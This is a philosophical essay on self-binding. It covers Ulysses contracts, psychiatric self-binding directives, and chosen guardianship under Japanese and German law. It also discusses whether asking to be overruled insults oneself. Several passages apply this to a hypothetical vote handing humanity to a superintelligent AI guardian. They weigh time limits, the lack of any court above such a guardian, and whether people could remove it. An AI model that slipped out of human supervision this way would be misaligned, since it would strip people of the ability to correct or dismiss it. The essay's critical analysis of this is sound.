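Some changes are deep enough to make the condition hard to apply. In *Remaining True to Ourselves* (2024), Franklin-Hall discusses dementia, whose later stages may cause people to lose their grip on what used to matter to them. A manic patient will probably return to her old outlook in a few weeks, but a patient with advanced dementia will not. Derek Parfit's work on personal identity raises a more radical worry, that a person who has lost all psychological continuity with her earlier self isn't governing herself when others follow her old instructions. Suzanne Dowie replies that such instructions might still bind other people as a contract such as life insurance does. That may be a good reason to honour a refusal of life-saving treatment, the case Dowie discusses. It is less comforting as a reason for using force on a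 person who is objecting, because we would have to give up the claim that the force carries out her own will.

### A plan or a passing desire

Critics of Ulysses contracts in psychiatry have called them strong paternalism, which means overriding a competent adult's choice for her own good. Weak paternalism means intervening only when there is doubt that the choice is really hers. The criticism is sharpest when a patient still passes the legal test of competence as she refuses treatment. Once she has lost competence, following her earlier wishes is much less controversial.

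Ryan Spellecy's dissertation *Ulysses Contracts* (2002) traces the criticism to the mistaken view that a person's beliefs and strongest desire determine what she chooses. On that view, a patient who now wants to refuse treatment has simply made a new choice. Spellecy prefers the philosopher Michael Bratman's planning theory. On that theory, plans resist change, and a strong desire to do something else isn't enough to cancel one. As Standing and Lawlor explain the argument in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care* (2019), a patient has changed her mind only if she has rationally reconsidered her plan. If she hasn't, the plan is still hers, and Spellecy concludes that doctors who enforce it are respecting her wishes.

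Spellecy gives the example of Lucy, a microbiology professor with schizophrenia. Her medication works well, but from time to time she decides that she has gone long enough without a relapse and no longer needs it. She stops taking it, grows suspicious, hears voices and disappears to live on the streets, until a police officer takes her to an emergency room. Someone in Lucy's position might want a Ulysses contract, but the test is hard to apply to her. She does reconsider her plan, and she has a reason, though a bad one, so an assessor must judge how well she reasoned as well as whether she reasoned at all. Standing and Lawlor hope that an assessor can do this without judging the decision itself. That would be difficult in Lucy's case, because her reasoning is flawed in that it leads her to stop the drug that keeps her well.

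A deeper objection is that competent adults are free to drop their plans for bad reasons or for none. Someone who gives up the piano on a whim hasn't rationally reconsidered her plan, but nobody may force her to keep playing. So even if Spellecy's argument shows that Lucy still has her plan, it doesn't follow that other people may hold her to it. Unlike the pianist, Lucy made an agreement asking them to do so, but whether such an agreement binds her was the original question.

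Standing and Lawlor have another defence, which doesn't require anyone to identify the real Lucy. They use an example, also found in Gerald Dworkin, of a man about to step onto a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him in time, a passer-by may hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, but must let him go if he does and still wants to cross. Similarly, the crew could tell Ulysses that he is free to return to the Sirens once the ship is out of earshot. Standing and Lawlor concentrate on the stage they call spiralling, when a patient shows signs of an approaching relapse but often still passes a competence test. They argue that treatment at that stage buys time to find out what she wants. Treating her only for that long limits the harm if the doctors are wrong, but some harm remains because she can't undo a fortnight of forced medication the way Ulysses can sail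 back to the island.

### From the mast to the hospital

When Schelling gave his lectures, American law offered people almost no way to bind themselves like this. A visitor to a weight-loss farm couldn't authorize the staff to keep him there once he asked to leave. People who feared their own violence could ask an institution to lock them up, but the staff had to release them if they later asked to be let out. Contracts need a second party, and Schelling observed that a promise to oneself, which he called a vow, had no legal standing.

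Psychiatry has since come closest to giving vows legal force. In a self-binding directive, a patient consents in advance to compulsory treatment in a future crisis. Unlike an ordinary advance directive, it is also signed by a member of the treatment team, and the patient can't revoke it in the circumstances she wrote it for, according to the German study *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*.

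The Netherlands has had a law on self-binding directives since 2008 and revised it in 2020. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) sets out the requirements. The patient must be at least 16 and have mental capacity, meaning she can make treatment decisions in line with her own values. An independent physician has to check her capacity, and she must consult the professional who treats her when writing the directive. It must describe the circumstances that call for compulsory treatment, give specific instructions for the treatment, set its maximum duration and state the conditions for ending it. Under German law, patients can't order compulsory treatment on their own terms. In England and Wales, a patient can ask in advance for an assessment and admission, but two doctors and a social worker still have to agree that she needs it.

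Dutch patients have made little use of the law. Treatment under a directive needs legal authorization, which can take more than four weeks, while a crisis can develop in days. According to Nauta and Meynen (2025), in *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*, critics have called the wider law on compulsory care a "bureaucratic monster", although both scholars welcome one of its stated aims, restoring patients' autonomy as far as possible. The checks that protect patients from doctors who act too soon can together keep a patient from getting the early treatment she requested in her directive.

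### Demeaned or in control?

*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest survey of what patients think of self-binding, an online questionnaire that the charity Bipolar UK sent to its mailing list in 2017. Of 932 people who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, 77% thought self-binding was a good idea, 13% were undecided and 10% were against it. The paper also analyses the reasons given by 565 of them, of whom 82% were in favour, 7% were ambivalent and 12% were against. The first set of figures is a better guide to the respondents' opinions, because undecided people were much less likely to explain themselves.

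Neither set is a good guide to what patients in general think. Fewer than 6% of the people on the mailing list completed a questionnaire, and those who gave reasons were mostly white British, female and well educated. The question also began by telling respondents that "some people think" self-binding is a good idea. It asked whether doctors should respect a person's plan even if she no longer agreed with it during an episode, but it didn't mention force. Many respondents knew about force, however. A third of those who gave reasons had been detained involuntarily, including 36% of supporters and 25% of opponents.

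Nearly nine in ten supporters said they favored the contracts because their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill. Only 8% mentioned empowerment, autonomy or rights, though some did so emphatically. One respondent, who already gives staff permission to detain them if necessary, wrote, "It gives back the power to me." Others spoke of their ill selves with a contempt that no doctor could decently express, and one compared listening to their ill self to letting lunatics run the asylum. Gergel and colleagues suggest that such language may be a deliberate exaggeration that helps people distance themselves from who they are when ill.

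About half of the opponents had practical worries, such as a directive going out of date. Forty per cent thought their judgments during an episode were still valid, and the same share objected on grounds such as rights or self-respect. One called self-binding "not empowering or respectful". Another insisted that they were still human even when mad, and entitled to make bad decisions. A third described being happy and productive during mania, and expected a psychiatrist to press for an agreement to treat it anyway. This respondent is a difficult case for Franklin-Hall's condition, because the well self and the manic self agree about the value of mania and only the psychiatrist dissents.

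Most respondents on both sides seem to have assumed that a directive would take effect only after they had lost the capacity to decide about treatment. It is therefore unclear whether the supporters would also endorse a directive in the hardest case, where doctors override a refusal by someone who is still competent.

The best evidence on people who have signed such contracts comes from a Dutch interview study. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) spoke to seven patients with directives, thirteen professionals and a policy expert. Most of them named greater autonomy as the main benefit. One patient found it less stigmatizing to say "I drew up a plan" than to say that an institution had imposed a measure because of the patient's limited insight, and added, "I felt less small." Another said that a crisis normally strips them of everything, and that deciding some things in advance, such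 as which hospital to avoid, preserves a little autonomy.

All seven people chose to sign, and anyone who found the idea demeaning would probably have refused, so their answers can't show how often signing feels demeaning. Three of the seven also worked in mental health institutions as peer experts, and may have thought better of the system than most patients do. Still, the answers show that people can ask others to overrule them without feeling belittled. One patient felt "less small" when comparing compulsory treatment on their own terms with compulsory treatment on someone else's. Without the contract, another patient could not be admitted compulsorily at all, because their crises never become dangerous enough to allow it.

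The most bitter remarks in the interviews came from a man whose directive asked for a particular drug instead of antipsychotics. Staff didn't give him the drug, which is usually used only to reduce side effects. He said that after twenty years he no longer expected them to follow what was on paper. *Implementing Advance Choice Documents as Part of Routine Mental Health Care* (Namasaba, Mohan and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation from South London, reports similar doubts. These documents record a patient's preferences but don't bind her if she later refuses treatment. Staff had helped patients create 77 of them. Patients and staff found the process empowering, but patients were sceptical that anyone would consult or honour the documents in a crisis.

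Much less is known about what the contracts achieve. *Steering clear of Akrasia* (Brenna, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the literature on their use in clinics and found the same basic idea under many names, including Odysseus Transfers and voluntary commitment contracts. According to the review, it is unclear what such agreements may contain in practice, how people use them and to what effect. Ruhr University Bochum (2023) announced a more confident conclusion from the research project behind much of the Dutch, German and British work, saying that the benefits of the contracts "clearly outweigh the risks". That conclusion drew on published arguments and on interviews with patients, relatives and professionals, so it rests more on what people value and expect than on measured results.

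### Terms a person can respect herself for signing

The Dutch requirements have much in common with the safeguards that Standing and Lawlor propose. Both are clearly meant to prevent abuse, but they also affect how insulting it is to be overruled.

When a directive names a specific trigger, a helper who acts on it makes only a narrow claim to know better. If a patient's directive tells her doctor to intervene after she has slept three hours a night for a week, a doctor who does so implies only that the patient misjudges her need for treatment at such times. Cornell's example of a friend who knows that baked goods are your weakness is similar. But triggers are hard to write. One Dutch patient's directive allows for "a bit of excitement", and the patient admitted that it is difficult to tell when normal excitement becomes the beginning of mania.

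A time limit means the person gets her authority back. John Stuart Mill thought the state should refuse to enforce agreements that irrevocably restrict a person's liberty, and compared them to selling oneself into slavery. Standing and Lawlor agree with him but reply that their contracts would be reviewed regularly and that a patient could cancel whenever she was well. In their example, if a man called Jack makes an appointment to cancel his contract, his doctors should accept that he has changed his mind. But if he first objects after the police have picked him up and a friend has reported that he stopped taking his medication, they have reason to doubt it.

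The person should also have chosen the measures and understand them. Standing and Lawlor would let people sign only if they had relapsed before, and only for treatments that had already worked for them. Adapting a suggestion by the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser, they would also let a patient state how much restraint she is willing to accept, and the contract would lapse if carrying it out required more. A patient who has made these choices leaves her doctors less room to substitute their judgment for hers.

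Finally, the standard for what counts as a mistake should be her own. Scholten and colleagues describe directives as a way for people to avoid harms they have defined themselves, such as debts, damaged friendships or feelings of shame. A doctor who prevents these harms doesn't have to believe he knows better than she does what a good life is.

None of this would satisfy the respondent who claimed a right to make bad decisions while mad. Even under an ideal contract, other people use force on someone who is refusing. But the terms explain much of how a self-respecting person could sign, and they can be compared with the terms of a ballot.

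### Two ballots as Ulysses contracts

Schelling asked in passing whether a majority of voters may ban dessert or cigarettes to discipline themselves. The guardian vote is a much larger measure of the same kind. Unlike any psychiatric directive, it also binds people who voted against it. But even if every voter had said yes, versions 1 and 4 would fare very differently by these standards.

| Term | Version 1 | Version 4 |
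|---|---|---|
| Named trigger | An attempted nuclear launch or engineered pandemic | None |
| Limited time | Ten years unless renewed | Permanent |
| Chosen measures | A veto | Any decision on a major public question |
| Own values as the standard | Almost everyone wants to avoid both catastrophes | The guardian works out what human interests require |

Version 1 is better than the psychiatric contracts in one respect. An act triggers it, so the guardian can stop a president's missiles without having to decide whether she is in her right mind. But voters who change their minds in the third year have to wait another seven years, whereas Standing and Lawlor's patient can cancel whenever she is well. The ballot also doesn't specify how the guardian may enforce a veto, such as whether it may imprison a missile's crew or only disable the missile. Better drafting could fix both problems, but it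 couldn't meet the requirement that people choose only treatments they have tried, because nobody has lived under a superintelligent guardian.

Version 4 has none of these terms, and its supporters can't use the bridge argument either. That argument allows a temporary restraint until the danger has passed, but under version 4 the restraint never ends.

The reason on the ballot in version 4 causes a further problem. People make a Ulysses contract when they see clearly, to bind themselves at a time when they won't. Ulysses gave his orders before he heard the song, and patients write their directives when they are well. If humans judge badly in general, they presumably judged badly on polling day too. A supporter could answer that people may be right about who should decide even if they are wrong about most other decisions, just as the widower knew that he couldn't be trusted with telephone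 calls. This is plausible for a weakness that someone has observed in himself many times, but less so for a choice that voters make once about an arrangement nobody has experienced.

Suppose that forty years later most people want the guardian gone. Under Franklin-Hall's condition, the vote binds them only if it is a better expression of values they still hold than their present wishes are. But those who voted have now lived under the guardian for forty years, so unless something has clouded their judgment, their later decision is better informed. People born after the vote are in a different position, because they had no will at that time to be held to.

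## How does the law treat adults who ask for a guardian?

Courts can appoint a guardian for a person without her agreement, but some legal systems also let an adult arrange her own guardianship while her judgment is good. She may be healthy but expect that old age will make her bad with money. Like a psychiatric self-binding directive, the arrangement is meant for a time when she may see things differently, but it covers bank accounts, contracts and care homes, and it can last for the rest of her life. Japan and Germany have detailed rules for this.

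### Choosing a guardian in Japan

A Japanese adult can choose her future guardian in a notarized contract that lists the matters the guardian may handle. The *Act on the Voluntary Guardianship Contract* (1999; English version by Japanese Law Translation) gives the guardian no powers until a mental disorder such as dementia has made the signer's judgment inadequate and a family court has appointed a supervisor. The signer, her spouse, a close relative or the future guardian can ask the court to appoint the supervisor. If anyone other than the signer asks, the court also needs her consent, unless she can no longer express a wish. She therefore usually agrees when she signs the contract and again after her judgment has declined.

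The supervisor reports to the court, can demand the guardian's accounts at any time and represents the ward when her interests conflict with the guardian's. The guardian's spouse, siblings, parents and children can't be the supervisor. The court can dismiss a guardian for misconduct or unfitness, and the ward herself may ask it to. In 2025, courts reported 26 cases of misconduct by professional guardians of all kinds, with losses of about 160 million yen, according to *後見人等による不正事例*, a tally by the Supreme Court of Japan (最高裁判所).

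Until the court appoints a supervisor, the signer can cancel the contract without giving a reason, as long as a notary certifies the cancellation. After that, she needs a legitimate reason and the court's permission. The guardian needs the same permission to quit.

The contract might disappoint the widower who keeps sending money to swindlers. His daughter could run his bank account, but she couldn't cancel an agreement he signed with a swindler, whereas a court-imposed guardian often could. The table compares the powers described in the health ministry's (厚生労働省) *成年後見制度の現状* (2026) and adds the numbers of users at the end of 2025 from the Supreme Court's annual statistical report, *成年後見関係事件の概況* (2026).

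| Arrangement | Users | Which of the ward's contracts can the helper cancel? |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guardianship | 2,833 | None |
| Assistance | 18,078 | Particular kinds chosen by the court |
| Curatorship | 58,162 | Major transactions, such as loans, and any others the court adds |
| Full guardianship | 180,828 | Everything except everyday purchases |

In Japan, a guardian whom the ward chose has less power over her than any other kind of guardian. We might expect the opposite if consent made interference more acceptable. The rule makes sense if the guardianship contract is meant to provide someone who can act for the ward while she keeps her own power to act, including the freedom to make mistakes.

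Someone who wants to be stopped has to apply for one of the other arrangements, and many people do. Across all four kinds, the person concerned was the most common applicant in 2025, at 24.8%, slightly ahead of municipal mayors. So chosen and imposed guardianship overlap more than the table suggests.

### Signing up and staying out

Voluntary guardianships make up about 1% of all guardianships in Japan, although far more people sign contracts for them. People signed about 17,000 new contracts in 2024, up from about 10,000 in 2015, according to *任意後見制度の利用促進* (2026), a Ministry of Justice (法務省) briefing on encouraging their use. Courts received only 881 requests for a supervisor in 2025.

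Much of the gap is harmless, since most signers are preparing for a decline that may never come. Of about 2,500 contracts that notaries described to the ministry in a 2025 survey, only 13 were meant to take effect at once. But some people don't want supervision even if the signer's judgment declines. In an earlier survey, the ministry wrote to about 180,000 signers and future guardians whose contracts had no supervisor yet, and about 26,000 replied. Asked why the signer had made the contract, 63% picked its public safeguards and 39% the freedom to choose the guardian. Yet among those who hadn't applied for a supervisor, 31% said they wouldn't apply, probably wouldn't, or didn't know whether they would if the signer's judgment declined. Their most common reason was that an ordinary power of attorney was working well enough, but about a quarter disliked being supervised. The published results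 don't separate signers from guardians, so the people who disliked supervision may mostly be guardians.

In June 2026 the Japanese parliament passed a reform that will take effect within two and a half years. Signers will be able to name anyone they trust, not only a relative, to ask the court to start the guardianship. The court will also be able to supervise the guardian directly if a separate supervisor is clearly unnecessary. The ministry gives the example of a guardian who is a lawyer, knows guardianship well, has already worked for the ward and has no business dealings with her. Courts already supervise the guardian directly in most imposed guardianships, and in 2025 they appointed a separate supervisor at the outset in only 3.4% of such cases.

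The reform changes imposed guardianship much more. It abolishes full guardianship and curatorship and leaves a system of assistants with specific powers, according to the ministry's summary of the new law, *成年後見制度に関する制度改正の状況について* (2026). Granting those powers will normally require the person's consent. People currently can't leave the system until they recover their decision-making ability, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan Enacts Bill Overhauling Guardianship System*, but the new law will let them leave when they no longer need the help, even if they haven't recovered that ability.

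The Japanese contract also raises a smaller version of the puzzle about voters who declare that humans judge badly, because a person needs some judgment to hand her judgment over. Otomo (2018), in *The mental capacity for a contract to be under the guardianship*, found no clear standard for how much she needs. Someone whose judgment is already declining can still sign if she has enough ability to make this particular contract. That test is sensible for a person choosing her daughter to pay the bills, but it would be harder to apply to a contract whose consequences nobody can foresee.

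### Applying for a custodian in Germany

A German adult who can't manage her affairs because of illness or disability can ask a court to appoint a custodian, and the court can also appoint one on its own initiative. These rules have been in section 1814 of the Civil Code since 2023. Two protections carry over from the older section, which is reproduced in LawEuro's *German Civil Code (BGB)* (2021). A court may not appoint a custodian against an adult's free will, and if her difficulties are purely physical, it may appoint one only if she applies, unless she can't make her wishes known.

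The word "free" limits the first protection. German courts treat a refusal as free only if the person can weigh the reasons for and against having a custodian and act on the conclusion. A court may therefore appoint a custodian for a woman whose dementia prevents this, even if she has refused one. A request is easier to accept than a refusal, since under the older text even someone without the capacity to make contracts could apply for a custodian.

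The ward keeps her legal capacity, including the right to marry, vote and make a will, according to Lexikon Betreuungsrecht, an online encyclopedia of custodianship law. But the court can require the custodian's consent for some transactions if the ward would otherwise be in serious danger. The custodian reports to the court every year and needs its approval before taking the gravest steps. These include confinement, coercive medical treatment and the prolonged use of bed rails, according to a leaflet from Amtsgericht Blumenthal, a local court in Bremen.

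If an adult applied for the custodian herself, the court must end the arrangement when she asks, unless it would now have to appoint one anyway. This makes the arrangement easier to leave than the Japanese one, though she may lose that option if her condition has worsened.

Germans who prefer to avoid the courts can instead sign a continuing power of attorney, the closest equivalent to the Japanese contract. It normally makes a custodian unnecessary. The court can still appoint someone to monitor the attorney, but it doesn't have to. Custodianship is far more common in Germany than guardianship is in Japan. More than a million Germans have a custodian, though not all of them applied for one.

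### The case for abolishing guardianship

Disability rights advocates object to guardianship even when guardians behave well. They rely mainly on Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, under which disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with everyone else. Legal capacity means being able to hold rights and to use them, for instance by signing a lease. The article also requires states to provide whatever support people need to exercise this capacity.

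In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention published its interpretation, General Comment No. 1, which distinguished supported from substituted decision-making. A friend who explains a lease to a woman with an intellectual disability supports her decision to sign it, whereas a guardian who signs it because he thinks the flat would be good for her substitutes his decision for hers. The committee concluded that states must abolish substituted decision-making, not just offer support alongside it.

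The committee's argument is about equality. People without disabilities keep the right to make their own decisions, even after making terrible ones. Mainly disabled people have to take tests of mental capacity, and those who fail can lose their equal standing before the law. This is close to the complaint that paternalism is an insult, except that here a court delivers the insult in a formal ruling. In 2022 the committee recommended that Japan amend its Civil Code with a view to abolishing substitute decision-making. The Ministry of Justice quotes the recommendation in *成年後見制度の見直しに向けた検討*, a paper prepared for the reform.

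The objection applies only partly to guardianship that a person has chosen. General Comment No. 1 treats planning ahead as a form of support, and everyone has a right to it. It also objects to substitute decision-makers whom others can appoint against a person's will, and to decisions based on her supposed best interests instead of her will and preferences. The Japanese signer chooses her guardian, who must respect her wishes, and she can still make her own contracts. But the Japanese contract doesn't let her decide for herself when her plan takes effect, without a finding that she lacks mental capacity, or end support at any time, and the committee thinks she should be able to do both.

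A defender of the contract can use the committee's principle to support it. A healthy businesswoman may appoint an agent to manage her affairs on terms that make the agent hard to dismiss. If a woman who expects to develop dementia couldn't do something similar, she would have less legal capacity than the businesswoman. This is a good argument for letting her sign the contract, but a weaker one for holding her to it after she has changed her mind, because few businesswomen need a judge's permission to dismiss an agent.

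Some governments deny that Article 12 requires abolishing guardianship. When Australia ratified the convention, it declared that it understood it to allow substituted decision-making as a last resort, with safeguards. Article 12 doesn't mention substituted decision-making, but it does call for safeguards, including proportionality, the shortest possible duration and regular review by an independent authority. Governments that want to keep guardianship can argue that such safeguards would be odd if nobody ever decided for anyone else. The committee answers that support can be abusive too, so it also needs safeguards.

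For people who can't communicate at all, the committee would replace "best interests" with the best interpretation of what the person would have wanted. A critic could reply that somebody else makes the decision under either standard. This objection is strongest when there is little evidence of what the person wanted, and a contract she signed while well can provide such evidence.

Japan's reform is a compromise between these positions. It narrows substitution but keeps a stronger option for people who generally lack the ability to make decisions. For them, a court can appoint an assistant with power to cancel important property transactions. When the upper house's legal affairs committee approved the bill, it cited Article 12 and urged the government to reserve this option for cases of real need.

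### What supervision does to the insult

A supervised guardian cannot easily claim the wholesale superiority that Cornell finds offensive. The daughter must show her accounts to a court because she might steal or make mistakes, just as her father might send money to swindlers. When he can ask a judge to dismiss her, the law also treats his complaint as worth hearing, even though a court has found his judgment inadequate.

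Supervision also implies something less flattering about the ward. The court appoints someone to watch her guardian because she probably can't do it herself, as the businesswoman can with her agent. But this claim covers only her abilities at one stage of her life, and nearly everyone who signs the Japanese contract makes it about a future that may never happen. The ballots in versions 2, 3 and 4 of the guardian vote state flatly that humans judge badly now.

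### No court above the guardian

The Japanese supervisor answers to a family court, and the court answers to laws made by a public of whom only about one in 500 has a guardian. If humanity were the ward, no one outside the guardianship would be left to oversee it. Every judge would be a ward of the guardian she was supervising, and so would every citizen who might protest if she supervised it badly.

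This matters less in version 1. The guardian would have only its two vetoes, so human courts would keep their own budgets, laws and police. A court could check afterwards whether missiles had been ready to launch. It wouldn't need to be as clever as the guardian, just as a family court judge can spot missing money without being a better investor than the person managing it. But some of the guardian's evidence might be beyond any human judge, who would then have to rely on the guardian's explanation. In version 3, the guardian would also set the court's budget and laws.

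A second superintelligence supervising the guardian could follow the evidence more easily. But Japan doesn't let a guardian's sister be the supervisor, and two systems built by the same company from similar data might have more in common than sisters do. Even if the two systems were independent, humanity would depend on two machines it couldn't check instead of one. Goertzel would build an inhibition against unpopular acts into his AI nanny, which might make it behave well but wouldn't give people anyone else to complain to.

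A supervisor would be useful even though the guardian in the vote is benevolent and keeps to its mandate. When an honest daughter is her father's guardian, her supervisor finds no wrongdoing, but he lets the father have her decisions examined without first having to persuade her that she is wrong. A guardian with no supervisor would be doing something valuable if it patiently explained itself to everyone who asked, but it would still be judging every complaint against itself.

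Human institutions could still do some of the supervising. The ballot could require an elected assembly's approval before the guardian used force or did anything irreversible, much as German custodians need approval before confining someone. The assembly could refuse without proving that the guardian was wrong. The ten-year limit in versions 1 to 3 goes further, because people could end the guardian's authority without showing misconduct or legitimate grounds. Whether people could make a superintelligence leave is a separate question. Version 4 has no such limit, and a ward who wanted the guardian dismissed would have to ask the guardian.

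## Can a person insult herself by what she freely chooses?

Fei-Fei Li said that no human should choose to let go of our dignity. Supervisors and time limits can protect a ward from a bad guardian, but they don't address her worry, which applies even when the guardian is perfect. She was worried about what people do to themselves by asking for a guardian. The dinner guests who wrote to ask for no dessert might be insulting themselves in the same way.

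It isn't obvious that a person can insult herself. An insult normally has a speaker and a target, and the target can object, demand an apology or forgive. A woman who calls herself an idiot after losing her keys is both speaker and target, and nobody expects her to apologize to herself.

Some wrongs need two people. Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt point out in *Wronging Oneself* that people can't steal their own property or push in ahead of themselves in a queue. But a person can injure herself, and insults seem more like injuries than thefts. On Cornell's theory, an insult requires only an act that implies something offensive about a person, and that person could be the one who acts. A man who walks around wearing a sign that reads "worthless" implies about himself what would be offensive if somebody else had hung the sign on him. It is harder to decide whether he also wrongs himself, and there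 is a well-known argument that he can't.

### A debt that the debtor can cancel

The philosopher Marcus Singer argued in 1959 that the idea of a duty to oneself contradicts itself. His argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* presents it, has three premises, from which the conclusion follows in two steps:

1. If A has a duty to B, then B has a right against A.
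2. If B has a right against A, B can give it up and release A from the duty.
3. Nobody can release herself from a duty.
4. Suppose a woman has a duty to herself. By premise 1 she has a right against herself, and by premise 2 she can release herself, which premise 3 rules out.
5. Therefore nobody has duties to herself.

Premise 3 needs the most explanation. If a friend owes you five dollars, he has to pay unless you let him off. If you owed yourself five dollars, you could let yourself off whenever paying was inconvenient, so it would hardly be a debt. Thomas Hobbes made the same point about rulers, arguing that a sovereign who can repeal any law that troubles him was never bound by it. Kant noticed the problem too, but still defended duties to oneself.

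If Singer is right, the man with the sign does himself no wrong, because by putting it on he gave up any claim not to be called worthless. Anyone who freely asks for a guardian could make the same argument.

Singer thought that when people say they owe something to themselves, they are saying emphatically that they have every right to do it and would be foolish not to. The philosopher Anita Allen asks why we should assume that people don't mean what they say. Singer's reading also doesn't fit some common moral opinions. Many people think it is wrong to accept humiliation just to fit in with a group, and they don't mean that it is imprudent, since accepting humiliation may be the surest way to fit in.

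The argument also leaves room for duties that are about oneself but owed to others. If you promise a friend to stop wearing tacky hats, the promise is about what you wear, but you owe it to your friend. So even if Singer is right, the man with the sign might wrong his children, or other people the sign seems to describe.

### Which premise to give up

Daniel Kading, one of Singer's first critics, attacked premise 2 by pointing out that if you make a promise to someone who then dies, the right survives but nobody is left to release you. This doesn't help with promises to oneself, because the person who could release you is always there. His objection to premise 1 has held up better. He thought that some duties come from agreements and involve rights, while others come from the effects of our acts on people's interests, including our own.

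Many followers of Kant also reject premise 1. A creditor can demand his money or cancel the debt. But if you have a duty to care about your neighbours because they matter, they can't cancel that duty, since they can't stop mattering just by saying so. You matter too, so you can't cancel your duty to care about yourself. This reply seems right for insults. If the man with the sign is at fault, it is because he treats himself as worthless when he isn't, and his agreement doesn't change what he is worth. Critics answer that a duty nobody can demand, waive or enforce is only a value or a virtue. That may not matter much here, because people can still have good reason to avoid a choice that shows a vice.

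Paul Schofield rejects premise 2 for duties to one's future self. He argues that a young smoker can't waive the complaint she will have when she is old and ill, because she doesn't yet occupy the point of view from which she would make it. Schofield applies this to Derek Parfit's example of a Russian nobleman who, as a young socialist, arranges things so that his older self can't give money to conservative causes. The nobleman has in effect made a Ulysses contract, and on Schofield's view he may have wronged the man he will become. Critics think this forbids too much, since a patient may surely take a drug that cures a serious illness now and has moderately bad side effects in ten years, without her older self's permission.

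Other philosophers give up premise 3. G. A. Cohen pointed out that a law can bind its maker until she repeals it, even if she could repeal it at any time. Daniel Muñoz extends this to rights in general. He thinks we have the same rights against ourselves as against other people, but that we normally waive them when we decide to do something to ourselves. He compares these rights to a fragile glass that turns to stone whenever something is about to hit it. Schofield replies that a duty which disappears whenever you decide to break it never constrains you, and he sees no reason to call it a duty.

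One way to answer Schofield is to set stricter conditions on self-release. Yuliya Kanygina argues that it has to be autonomous. In her example, Linda, a diabetic who knows the risks, craves a cake and tells herself that a piece or two can't do any harm. Her guilt afterwards seems appropriate, which suggests that she never properly released herself. Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt apply the standards we use for consent between people, under which a decision waives nothing if it is coerced, incompetent or badly informed. If you fill a room with lavender oil because you weren't listening when a friend warned you of her allergy, you wrong her. They think you wrong yourself in the same way if you carelessly set off your own allergy.

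The Kantians can therefore criticize even a free and well-informed choice if it treats the chooser as though she didn't matter, but Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt usually have to find something wrong with how she made it. Both could criticize a choice based on a mistake about her own rights.

### The Uncle Tom, the Self-Deprecator and the Deferential Wife

Hill (1991), in *Servility and self-respect*, first published in 1973, asks whether servility can be as much a vice as arrogance, even when servile people sacrifice only their own interests. Hill imagines three characters. The man he calls the Uncle Tom is Black, steps aside for white people and doesn't complain when less qualified whites take over his job. He does this because he believes that, as a Black man, he is owed less, and not as a pretense to stay out of trouble. The Self-Deprecator is so ashamed of his own failures that he is "content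 to be the instrument of others", though he has no such belief about any group. The Deferential Wife buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and makes love whenever he is in the mood. She does this gladly because she believes a wife's role is to serve her husband, and she counts any wishes of her own as less important than his.

Their fault isn't that they give way to other people. A Black man who saw through the racism around him might behave exactly like the Uncle Tom out of prudence, because he would lose his job if he protested. A wife might let her husband choose the guests because he lets her choose the holidays. Sacrifice isn't servile in itself either. *Self-Respect Paternalism* (Midtgaard, 2022) gives the example of someone who fully understands her rights and sets her interests aside out of love for a partner or a child.

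Hill's characters go wrong by misunderstanding their equal moral rights or by valuing them too little. The Uncle Tom thinks his rights depend on his race. The Self-Deprecator thinks he has to earn rights that nobody has to earn. The Deferential Wife may not realize she is entitled to refuse her husband. If she came to believe that she was, but kept deferring to him out of timidity or for some minor advantage, she would understand her rights but undervalue them.

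Hill bases his objection to servility on an idea from Kant. Morality gives everyone certain rights, and a person who respects morality must also respect the place it gives her. A servile person doesn't, even if nobody else has grounds for complaint. This objection doesn't require that she literally violate her own rights, which Hill considers absurd. Singer's argument doesn't apply to it, because respect for morality isn't an obligation to herself that she could cancel.

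Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt think that the Deferential Wife wrongs herself. If she agrees to sex only because she believes she must, her agreement doesn't properly waive her rights against her husband or against herself. She may not be to blame, since other people may have kept her ignorant. This account works well for a wife who doesn't know that she can refuse, but less well for the timid wife, who knows she can and seems to give valid consent. Hill can still say that the timid wife values herself too little, whereas Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt would have trouble saying that she wrongs anyone.

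In *Self-respect reconsidered*, a later essay in the same book, Hill admits that his account doesn't cover every lack of self-respect. People also respect themselves for their merits, and someone who lacks that respect because she has no special merits may still understand her rights. The widower can therefore think he is hopeless at judging telephone calls without being servile, as long as he doesn't conclude that he counts for less.

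### Following the doctor's orders

Hill's account suggests two questions to ask about anyone who defers. Does she know that the decision is hers to hand over? Does she defer because the other person is better placed to make it, or because she thinks her own interests matter less?

A patient can defer to her doctor almost completely without being servile. Suppose she takes whatever he prescribes and never reads the leaflet, because he went to medical school and she didn't. She would expect a judge or a government minister to defer to a doctor in the same way, and if hers ignored her complaints of pain, she would find another.

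The woman after her in the waiting room takes the same tablets just as obediently. They make her dizzy, but she doesn't mention it because she thinks an important man shouldn't have to bother with someone like her. She gives a different answer to the second question, though the two patients might look the same in the doctor's records. A third patient also keeps quiet about her dizziness, because she dreads making a fuss. She understands that she has every right to mention it and would be furious if her daughter suffered in silence, but she undervalues her own right to speak up.

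The test becomes harder to apply when the decision isn't purely medical. Suppose the first patient has cancer, and another round of treatment would probably give her two more months, most of them in hospital. Her doctor knows more than she does about what the treatment would do, but not about whether she would rather be at home. If she still leaves the choice to him, his training no longer explains why. She may have a good reason, for example that she is exhausted or that he has known her for twenty years. But she might have slipped from thinking that he knows more about medicine to thinking that her own wishes don't much matter, and she might find it hard to tell whether she had.

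### When someone asks out of self-contempt

Suppose the widower asks his daughter to decide everything for him because he thinks he is only a burden and his wishes no longer matter. She might do better to refuse, but refusing for the sake of his self-respect would itself be paternalistic.

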